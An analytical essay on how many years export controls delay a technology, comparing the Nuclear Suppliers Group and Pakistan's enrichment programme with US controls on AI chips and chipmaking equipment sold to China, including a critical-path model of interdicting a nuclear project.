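# How many years export controls delay a technology: nuclear programmes and Chinese AI compared

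## What nuclear and chip export controls restrict

An export control requires a company to get its government's permission, usually a licence, before selling certain goods abroad. Since the 1970s, the main nuclear exporters have controlled sales of equipment that another state could use to make nuclear weapons. Since 2019, and on a large scale since October 2022, the United States and some of its allies have controlled sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Such controls rarely stop a determined state permanently, so the debate over their value is now about how many years they delay the buyer.

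### Fissile material and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. The basic physics has been public for decades, but the material must be produced in an industrial plant. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of the nuclear exporters' cooperation based on British archives, explains the two ways to produce it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, today usually with gas centrifuges. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both need specialised equipment, which a government must buy or build if it cannot buy the finished material. Nuclear export controls therefore restrict the plants and machines for both methods as well as the material itself.

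The present system of nuclear export controls dates from 18 May 1974, when India used Canadian and American technology to set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor without safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear goods stay in civilian use. Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee of 1971, which kept a short list of nuclear goods that members would sell only under safeguards. But its work was based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which France and some other countries had not joined. The United States therefore invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to a new series of meetings, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

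By September 1977 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had fifteen members and an agreed text, which the IAEA published in February 1978. The core of the text was a list of goods especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, called a "trigger list" because selling any item on it triggered conditions. The buyer had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, to guard them physically, and not to enrich uranium above 20% in a supplied plant without the seller's consent. The members agreed only to exercise "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

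The text had two large gaps. It required safeguards only on the goods sold, because France would not make sales conditional on safeguards at every nuclear site in the buyer's country. Its list also left out dual-use items, goods with ordinary civilian uses that can also serve a weapons programme. British officials called these the "grey area". Stewart attributes the failure to close both gaps mainly to the French position and partly to the Carter administration, which cared most about reprocessing and pursued it in another forum. The full group did not meet for almost fourteen years after September 1977. For much of that time Pakistan was buying goods for its centrifuge programme, largely dual-use ones, and governments that wanted to stop a sale had to telephone one another.

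The group met again because of Iraq, a signatory of the Non-Proliferation Treaty where inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Much of the effort had gone into acquiring dual-use items not covered by the guidelines and using them to build goods on the trigger list, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* The members met in The Hague in March 1991 and settled a second list at Warsaw in April 1992. It had 67 categories of dual-use goods, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. That July, a British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had agreed to the list and meant to bring it into effect by the end of the year (Hansard 1992). France had by then dropped its objection, and the Warsaw meeting also made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities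 a condition of new trigger-list sales to states without nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and remains voluntary. Each government issues its own licences, and nobody can punish a member that ignores the guidelines. To limit undercutting, a government that refuses a sale under the dual-use arrangement notifies the others, and they agree not to approve the same item without consulting it first. The largest exception to the guidelines is a 2008 waiver for India.

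A programme that did most of its buying before 1992 faced a common list of plainly nuclear goods and, for everything else, whatever controls each country had. An estimate of delay based on such a programme reflects those uneven controls, and is weaker evidence of how much delay the fuller system of the 1990s could cause.

### From a design to an AI chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but own no factories to make them. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes the chips in a fabrication plant, or "fab". Dozens of kinds of machine add and remove material on a thin disk of silicon, called a wafer, in hundreds of steps until it carries many copies of the circuit. Equipment accounts for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think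 tank.

Lithography, which uses light to print the circuit's pattern on the silicon, is the step that matters most for the controls. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The older of the two generations at issue, immersion DUV, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and focuses it through a film of water, which sharpens the image. The newer one, EUV, uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. EUV is a bottleneck because only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines, fabs need them for the most advanced chips, and nobody has yet found them easy to replace. They sell for up to nearly $400 million each, and IAPS estimates that bringing them to market took €6 billion and 17 years of research and development.

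Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a "node" and label it with a length, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means more transistors in the same area and usually more calculation for the same electricity. However, no part of a 7 nm chip has to measure seven nanometres. Manufacturers can make chips at the same node on different kinds of machine. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC, for example, makes 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines by multipatterning, which prints one fine layer in several steps.

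The processor by itself is of little use for AI. It needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory closely together in one unit. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, named memory, packaging and processors as the three things that decide whether China catches up. It thought that Washington had limited direct leverage over memory and packaging, but that Congress could still act decisively on processors.

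A government can restrict exports of finished chips or of the machines used to make them. Nuclear rules likewise cover both fissile material and the plants that produce it. A state cannot build a bomb with less than a certain amount of fissile material, whereas AI developers can use almost any number of chips. Having fewer chips reduces their compute (the amount of calculation available for training or running models) but does not eliminate it.

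### The chip controls since 2019

The West controlled exports of chipmaking machines during the Cold War, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body of more than forty states, took over those rules in 1996. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, which makes new controls hard to add. The United States has therefore negotiated with its allies one at a time. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there.

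On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, imposed much broader controls. This first round covered both the advanced processors that train and run AI models and the equipment for making them, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. BIS can require a licence because of what the item is, who is buying it (Huawei, for example, is on a list of restricted firms), or what the buyer will probably do with it. It also applies US law to some goods made abroad, so a Japanese toolmaker that uses American software or machines to build a chipmaking tool may need a US licence to ship it to China.

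In October 2023 BIS extended the controls by changing the performance limits to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fall just within the old limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, but the second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

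Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. The Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, and the government has tightened them several times since, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. Older immersion machines, which IAPS rates as highly capable, can still go to China.

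US policy on selling finished chips to China has repeatedly tightened and loosened. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. Washington imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025, relented in July, and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese firms from buying it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. It was Nvidia's second-best AI chip at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the conditions included caps on volume, testing in the United States and a 25% tariff.

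Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but this time the Chinese government caused the delay. The first deliveries arrived only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In early November some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping any. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Part of China's chip shortage in late 2026 is therefore Beijing's own choice, and attributing all of it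 to American controls would overstate their effect.

Chinese companies can also get compute by renting it in data centres abroad. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 aims to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.

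"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small installation for a large AI developer. Sites that share work over a network count as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still amend the new rule.

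The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), now before Congress, would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and bring the Netherlands and Japan into line. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). The bill would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to match American controls on China, after which the United States would restrict their toolmakers itself. Stan quotes the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, telling parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far" and that, if it passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it.

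Supporters of the MATCH Act want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a package of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who generally favours restrictions, has called the act too broad, and it may slip into next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, when the act was still a bill. Forecasts of Chinese chip production that assume continued sales of older immersion machines therefore depend on a policy that Congress could change within months.

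### Time as the aim

American officials have described the aim of chip controls as keeping a technological lead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first big rule, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time. It argues that hardware controls will largely fail to do this because developers can get more out of the chips they have and smuggling is widespread.

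The formal aim of the nuclear guidelines, according to NTI, is to ensure that peaceful trade does not contribute to nuclear weapons. They do not mention a delay in years. A government that is refused an item can still try to make it at home or find a seller outside the suppliers' group. Iraq had begun trying to make items at home, using dual-use goods that the group's guidelines did not yet cover. Against a government this determined, suppliers can realistically gain only time, during which its leaders may lose power, change their minds or negotiate a deal.

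Nuclear suppliers want a particular state to get the bomb later, regardless of what anyone else does. The chip controls concern how far China is behind the United States in AI, which also depends on how fast American firms advance.

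## Defining the delay: milestone, counterfactual and critical path

A delay is the difference between two dates. One is the date on which a country reaches some milestone with export controls in force, and the other is the date on which it would have reached the same milestone without them:

Delay = date with controls − date without controls

To estimate the delay, an analyst chooses a milestone and subtracts the date it would have been reached without the controls from the date it is reached with them. If a country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2010 but would have tested one in 2007 without the controls, the controls delayed it by three years. The 2010 date may be well documented, but the 2007 date has to be estimated because it belongs to the counterfactual, the course events would have taken without the controls. If the milestone is still in the future, both dates are estimates, and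 an error in either changes the estimated delay by the same amount.

### Choosing the milestone

A country can often build the first example of a technology years before it can produce it in useful quantities. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), secret at the time, compared the dates on which the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered equivalent civilian products. By that measure, the American lead ranged from at least three years in internal memory devices to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The assessment added that the lead would have been at least several years longer if the volume and quality of production could have been included.

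The length of a delay depends on whether the milestone is first delivery or large-scale use, as with Soviet microprocessors. The Soviet Union was four to six years behind in first deliveries. But companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would be roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips. A Soviet weapons designer might have had a microprocessor about five years after an American designer did, but Soviet industry was much further from using them on the American scale.

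These figures are leads, not delays, but the length of a delay also depends on the choice of milestone. The CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and that everybody else would face shortages. If so, controls that made computers scarcer would have delayed the favoured projects only a little and ordinary factories a great deal. An analyst would therefore have found a short delay using "first military use" as the milestone and a long one using "modernised industry".

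For nuclear programmes, the usual milestone is the first weapon, or enough fissile material for one, because even a single bomb changes how other governments treat its owner. A single AI chip has no such effect, so a better milestone for chips is the date when a useful quantity is available. For AI models, the estimate also needs a formula that converts compute into time, because a developer with fewer chips can still train a model, but more slowly.

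### Delay and gap

A gap is how far one country trails the leader at a given moment, whatever the cause. An American company delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, for instance, and the CIA expected no Soviet one before 1985 at the earliest, which made the gap at least nine years. Gaps are easier to measure than delays because both dates come from events that happen. A simple sum relates the two:

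Gap = gap there would have been without controls + delay

The sum holds only if the controls don't affect the leader's progress, but they may. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* points out that lost export sales can reduce investment and innovation at American firms. In that case the controls slow the leader too, and the gap grows by less than the delay.

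The size of a technology gap is weak evidence of how much delay export controls caused, as the Soviet semiconductor industry shows. A 1986 CIA report estimated that the industry was eight to nine years behind its American counterpart, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. The agency judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. Nobody knows how much of the gap the controls caused and how much would have existed without them. The CIA's "possibly" is consistent with a delay of one or two years, if Soviet chipmakers with free access to Western equipment would still have been seven years behind, and with no delay, if they would have been eight or nine years behind anyway.

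The CIA's assessment of Soviet computers, written a year earlier, makes a small delay plausible. Export controls are not among the many reasons it gives for the Soviet lag, which include central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, managers with no incentive to take risks, and officials who feared that computers would weaken their control of information.

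The Soviet Union was able to buy some equipment from abroad, and what its industry did with that equipment is about as close as one can get to observing the counterfactual. In the 1970s it bought a complete factory from Japan for making plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory. The factory was handed over in December 1976 with a capacity of 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm had itself stopped making that kind of memory in the year of the handover. Merton also reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, yet a survey years later found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

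Neither case settles the question for semiconductors, and other evidence suggests that access to Western technology helped the Soviets a lot. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of Cold War export controls with today's, reports that the US Defense Department used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate how far Soviet acquisitions had narrowed the American lead in microelectronics. It concluded that they had cut the lead from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If the Soviets could gain about six years from technology they mostly had to steal or smuggle, they might have gained more by buying it openly. However, the Defense Department's figure for the mid-1980s is some four years below the CIA's, so the two agencies disagreed even about the size of the gap, which is supposed to be easier to estimate than how much each cause contributed to it.

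A gap can also change when the delay does not. In 1985 the CIA expected the American lead in microprocessors to grow as 32-bit chips matured in the United States. That progress would have widened the gap without delaying any Soviet project.

### The critical path

Export controls can delay a particular item without delaying the whole programme by as much. Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence indicated that Moscow's collectors met only about a third of their requirements for Western technology each year. The National Academies panel took this as a sign that the Soviets had some trouble getting what they wanted when they wanted it. The panel wrote that it was "not known" how far those delays had held up the deployment of weapons.

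The US Office of the Secretary of Defense found a similar mismatch in Soviet weapons programmes. According to its report *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Western documents and hardware shortened some advanced research projects by up to two years and some early ones by as much as five, but the basic time for getting the resulting weapons into service stayed "about the same". Perhaps Soviet designers used the time saved to make better weapons, or perhaps some other part of the work had always determined when they entered service.

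To find out which tasks determine a project's finish date, project managers list every task, how long it takes and which tasks must come before it. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. A task off the critical path has slack, meaning it can run late by a certain amount before it delays the project.

Blocking a task off the critical path can delay a project more than blocking one on it. Military planners usually assume the opposite, according to Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), who give a small counterexample in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*. Their imaginary project has six tasks. Five form the critical path and take four weeks each, and blocking any one of them delays the project by two weeks. The sixth takes 12 weeks and has two weeks of slack. Blocking it adds six weeks, of which the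 slack absorbs two, so the project finishes four weeks late.

For a single blocked task, the rule is:

Project delay = task delay − slack, or zero if the slack is larger

An export control on an item that the buyer does not need for another three years may therefore cause no delay, however hard the item is to get. But an item that looks unimportant because the buyer does not need it yet can matter most if finding a replacement takes long enough.

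### A model of a whole nuclear project

Brown and his colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School, applied the method to an invented medium-sized developing country that secretly sets out to make a first small batch of nuclear weapons. The country's project has about 200 tasks and 600 links between them, and it needs only one of three alternative routes to enriched uranium.

One model of delay is a contest with two moves. The side trying to delay the project chooses which tasks to block. The builder sees which tasks are blocked, then takes the fastest remaining route and spends extra money to speed up other tasks. The solution is the set of blocked tasks that makes the project finish latest, assuming the builder responds as well as it can. This is a fairer test than adding up the time lost on each item, because a government that wants a bomb will look for a way around a blocked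 delivery.

Undisturbed, the project takes 260 weeks, or five years. With a budget of $380 million for the builder, the results are as follows.

| Tasks blocked | Weeks to finish | Delay in weeks | Delay in years | Weeks added by the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 316 | 56 | 1.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 350 | 90 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 3 | 352 | 92 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 368 | 108 | 2.1 | 16 |

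The first two blocks account for 90 of the 108 weeks. Once they are in place, other chains of tasks matter more, and slack absorbs part of any further delay. The delays from separate controls therefore do not simply add up, and blocking four tasks delays this project by less than twice as much as blocking one.

The drop to two weeks at the third block probably looks sharper than it is. For three and four blocks, the table gives the best plans the computer found before it stopped, and better ones may exist. The true maximum could be as high as 374 weeks for three blocks and 386.5 for four, which would mean delays of 2.2 and 2.4 years respectively.

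With two tasks blocked, an extra $100 million let the builder finish only about ten weeks sooner. Knowing what its opponent was doing also helped little. In another run with two blocked tasks, a builder that did not notice the blocks finished in 356 weeks, and one that knew about them and changed its plans finished in 348.

That last result looks encouraging for export controls partly because of how Brown and colleagues count blocked tasks. One "blocked task" in their model can mean one task on each of the three routes, since they assume that the controlling side will have learned which route the builder has chosen by the time it matters. The same budget then covers all three routes, so the builder cannot escape the controls by switching. A real government that guessed the route wrong would achieve less.

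The model's largest assumption is the length of each task's delay. It assumes rather than calculates how long a country needs to find another supplier or learn to make a part itself, using a fixed figure for each task of between four months and five years. Its costs are fictitious. If the task delays are too long, so is the project delay. The figures of 1.1 to 2.1 years are therefore useful for showing how delays combine, but they are poor evidence of how long any actual export control has delayed anyone.

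In another run, the builder can buy its enriched uranium and has plenty of money to speed up the work, and the project takes 208 weeks. It takes 260 weeks when the builder has to produce the material. So a ban on selling the material delays this imaginary country by about one year. Producing the material takes much longer than that, but much of the remaining work has to be done either way and goes on in parallel with production.

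### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to credit the controls with the whole technological gap. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead over the Soviets of about two to five years. That range is the length of the whole lead, and "contributed to" leaves open how much of it was due to the controls.

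Ignoring other ways to get the technology is a subtler mistake. A study sponsored by the Defense Department in 1985 looked at 79 export applications that Washington had refused, and estimated that the Soviet Union would have saved between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year if it had received the goods. The National Academies panel objected that nobody had checked whether the Soviets had got the same technology elsewhere, or could have, or whether they were capable of using it. The panel thought that assuming a refused buyer goes without became less realistic for any given product as time passed, which is a particular problem for estimates in years. A control may work well for 18 months and then hardly at all, and an analyst who assumes that it worked for a decade will badly overestimate the delay.

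It is also unwise to trust the controlling government's own figure without seeing how it was calculated. The panel asked the Defense Department for the data behind its estimates and did not receive them, and it found that the most widely quoted number, a cost of perhaps $20–50 billion a year, had no support in the text of the study. Officials who run a control programme have an interest in finding that it works, but not every official figure is too high. The CIA, which did not run the controls, was "consistently bearish" about them, according to one of its economists, whom Merton quotes. Figures from the other side need the same care, since Soviet managers tended to exaggerate how much time and money stolen technology had saved them. The official estimate that controls delayed Pakistan's nuclear programme by two years therefore needs checking against other evidence.

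Finally, analysts sometimes use an old forecast as the counterfactual. If an intelligence agency warned that a country could have a bomb in five years and it took ten, they would count the extra five years as delay. But such warnings often give the earliest possible date rather than the most likely one, and a programme can miss that date for reasons unrelated to controls. If the forecast already allowed for the controls, the gap between the forecast and actual dates does not measure their effect.

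Forecasts can be wrong about the technology as well as the country. In the early 1980s, experts often predicted that chipmakers would need X-rays or electron beams to print the next generations of memory chips. By the time of the CIA's 1985 assessment, firms had made prototypes of a one-megabit chip by improving their existing optical lithography. Anyone relying on the predictions would have expected a ban on X-ray and electron-beam machines to stop a country from making such chips, but improved optical lithography was enough to make them.

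## Checking an official estimate: Pakistan's two-year delay

In August 1981 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) estimated that export controls, and American pressure on other suppliers to tighten theirs, had delayed Pakistan's uranium enrichment by about two years. The estimate covers one country, one technology and less than three years of effort. Enough American documents from the period are now public to check it.

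### Two routes to a bomb

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the weapons programme in January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India. According to Perkovich's *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them?* (2006), he asked his scientists for a bomb within three years. They planned to use plutonium. A Belgian firm agreed to build them a pilot reprocessing plant near Islamabad, and a French firm, SGN, was to build a much larger one at Chashma.

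A second route opened in 1974, when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto offering to help with enrichment. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, the European enrichment company, and went home in January 1976 to run the project. He also knew which European firms could supply the parts.

American intelligence missed Pakistan's enrichment effort for more than two years because its analysts expected the country to use plutonium. In April 1978 the CIA judged that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away", in a study that did not consider enrichment, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). Khan's buyers were making good progress by then.

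### The campaign of 1978 to 1981

In 1978, British customs officials noticed that Pakistan was repeatedly buying inverters, electrical devices that regulate the speed of centrifuges, from the British operations of an American company, Emerson Electric. Inverters were dual-use items, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list did not cover them. By the time Britain banned their export, Pakistan had received a shipment, and its engineers soon learned to copy the devices.

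In November 1978 Britain and the United States each sent demarches, or formal diplomatic approaches, to other members of the suppliers' group. The British one concerned inverters. The American one went to 12 governments and was mainly about Chashma, which Pakistan was trying to finish without the French. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*, most governments promised to help, but a West German diplomat replied that controls in his country, where Pakistan had made significant purchases, were already "more than adequate". Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on any list.

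Washington had sent about 300 demarches by August 1981, according to *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981), a secret memo by an ACDA official for an intelligence working group. The aim was to slow the programme by exploiting Pakistan's shortage of engineers. If Pakistan could not buy a part made to specification, it would have to divert skilled people to making it.

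The memo lists several successes. France stopped a company from shipping 9,000 of the 10,000 centrifuge bellows that Pakistan had ordered. West Germany tightened its controls on inverters, and Norway refused to sell equipment for making zirconium. Shortly before Williamson wrote, Switzerland had seized about 500 centrifuge rotors, the first shipment of an order for some 6,500. Two years earlier the State Department had reported that Pakistan planned a plant of 7,000 centrifuges, so in 1981 Pakistan was apparently still trying to buy a critical component of most of its machines from abroad.

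### What the two years meant

Williamson wrote that the cumulative effect of the controls on enrichment had been "a delay of approximately two years". The Wilson Center's summary shortens this to a "two-year delay", which sounds more exact. Williamson thought the delay in reprocessing was harder to assess but probably shorter. A shortage of zirconium alloy had almost halted production of reactor fuel outside international safeguards, and computers were hard to get. He conceded that the controls had not been a serious obstacle in most other areas.

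He did not explain how he arrived at two years, or say which milestone Pakistan would reach two years late. It might have been the first working group of centrifuges, the first bomb's worth of uranium or the completion of the whole plant. Pakistan had not yet produced enough uranium for a bomb, so if that was the milestone, both dates behind his estimate were still forecasts.

The campaign had been running for 33 months when Williamson wrote. If the two-year delay was time already lost, Pakistan had achieved in those 33 months only what it would otherwise have done in nine. That is hard to reconcile with a CIA report of April 1980, which described work on the enrichment plant at Kahuta as moving ahead quickly. Williamson may have included delays still to come, for instance while Pakistan looked for new rotors, but then the figure was partly a prediction.

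ACDA also had an interest in the answer, because it was assessing its own work. The working group had asked the State Department's intelligence bureau to write the report, but ACDA took over because it had initiated nearly all the demarches. Still, the memo was secret, went to specialists who could challenge it, and admitted where the controls had done little. An agency that only wanted to look good would probably have claimed more for reprocessing.

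### What Pakistan already had

Pakistan had bought a lot before suppliers began to refuse to sell. In January 1979, two assistant secretaries of state, Saunders and Pickering (1979), reported in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program Policy and Legal Implications for the United States* that Pakistan had received a significant quantity of items for the enrichment plant from Western European firms since August 1977. Pakistan was reportedly running small numbers of centrifuges and had begun to put up the buildings.

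An intelligence warning from the same month went further. It said Pakistan had probably acquired all the designs, plans and expertise critical to running a centrifuge plant, and might already have the main missing components. It predicted that export controls would "marginally complicate" the programme, according to the National Security Archive. This was too pessimistic about the controls in one respect, because the stolen designs lacked features that the Dutch had developed to stop centrifuges from vibrating and crashing. Khan's engineers had to solve that problem themselves.

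Pakistan's purchases before November 1978 limit how much the campaign could have delayed its first bomb. The blocked orders for bellows and rotors were large, but a plant needs far fewer machines to make enough uranium for one bomb slowly than to make enough for several bombs a year. The campaign may therefore have limited the size of Pakistan's arsenal more than it delayed the first weapon. ACDA estimated that in 1987 Pakistan could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

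### Comparing the forecasts with the results

The forecast by Saunders and Pickering can serve as a rough counterfactual. They thought Pakistan would need at least two years to get its first thousand centrifuges running and at least two more to make enough uranium for one device, which meant early 1983 at the soonest. They said that a successful effort to restrict components "could slow significantly" the enrichment programme, so their four-year minimum probably did not include the full effect of such restrictions. In March 1979 American intelligence similarly estimated that Pakistan could have enough highly enriched uranium for a test by 1983, with 1984 "more likely".

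If the controls had then delayed Pakistan by two years, later forecasts should have moved to 1985 or 1986, but at first they did not. In June 1981, seven weeks before Williamson's memo, the State Department's intelligence bureau thought Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test before 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The bureau had originally been asked to write the report that ACDA took over. A national estimate in 1982 put the first feasible test in late 1983 or 1984. Either the analysts had allowed for the controls all along, or they thought Pakistan was keeping to its schedule.

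The dates of Pakistan's later steps are also disputed. The first three dates in this table come from the Congressional Research Service and the last from Perkovich.

| Whose account | What Pakistan had | When | Against the 1984 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Some highly enriched uranium | 1983 | 1 year early |
| Feroz Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official | A device ready for testing | End of 1984 | On time |
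| ACDA | Enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices | By 1986 | Up to 2 years late |
| Perkovich | A basic explosive capability | 1987 | 3 years late |

The programme finished roughly when the Americans had expected if the Pakistani dates are right, but two or three years late if the American dates are, which fits ACDA's estimate well. The two sets of dates may partly describe different milestones, since a plant can produce some highly enriched uranium long before it has produced enough for a bomb. In 1985 the US National Intelligence Council still thought that Pakistan was probably a year or two from being able to make enough. Neither side's dates are fully reliable, because A. Q. Khan had a reputation to protect and American analysts had already missed the enrichment programme once.

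Even the late dates do not prove that the controls caused the delay, because the vibrating centrifuges would have slowed Pakistan anyway. In 1984 Pakistan also promised Washington that it would make only low-enriched uranium. It had broken that promise by 1986, but may have kept it for a while. The early dates do not prove that the controls failed, either. If Pakistan would have had its uranium in 1982 without the controls, two years before the forecast, then getting it in 1984 was a two-year delay.

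The delay could therefore have been two years or close to zero. A delay of much more than three years is hard to reconcile with the evidence, because Pakistan had enough uranium by 1986 and American officials did not think it could have had enough before 1983, even if its buying went well. One to two years seems reasonable, mainly because so many refused orders are on record, but nobody has measured the effect on the programme.

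The answer would be different for a weapon that Pakistan could reliably use. The 1984 device was so large that only a C-130 cargo plane could carry it, with no assurance of accuracy. According to Feroz Khan, Pakistan did not have a device that a fighter aircraft could deliver until 1995. The 1979 forecasts were about fissile material and a first test, so they provide no counterfactual date for a deliverable weapon.

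### Chashma, the route that France closed

Pakistan signed its contract for the Chashma reprocessing plant in 1974, and France cancelled it in 1978 under American pressure, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan's Chashma reprocessing plant may be completed* (2015). French officials had come to believe that Pakistan wanted the plant for weapons. Before the cancellation, President Giscard d'Estaing proposed altering the plant so that it would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used in a bomb. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, refused.

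Pakistan tried to carry on alone and looked for technology in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. Saunders and Pickering thought it unlikely to finish in under eight years. Washington discouraged China from stepping in, and a US official later described the complex to the journalist Mark Hibbs as "an empty shell" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2007). Satellite images from 2007 showed that work had resumed. In February 2015, 37 years after the French withdrew, Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015) judged in *Pakistan's Chashma Plutonium Separation Plant* that the plant was possibly operational.

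Part of those 37 years was Pakistan's own choice. A reprocessing plant needs spent fuel, and inspectors watched the fuel at Pakistan's only power reactor, near Karachi. Pakistan had no reactor of its own for making weapons plutonium until 1998. By then it had been making bomb material from uranium for more than a decade, so it had little reason to hurry at Chashma.

The programme as a whole needed only one route to work:

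Date of first bomb material = the earlier of the uranium date and the plutonium date

Suppose, using invented dates, that Pakistan would have had enough uranium in 1982 and enough plutonium in 1985 without controls, and that controls pushed those dates to 1984 and 2000. The plutonium route is then 15 years late but the programme only two, because uranium would have come first in any case. The result depends on which material would have been ready first without controls. If plutonium would have been ready in 1980, the programme is four years late, and the French decision accounts for two of those years.

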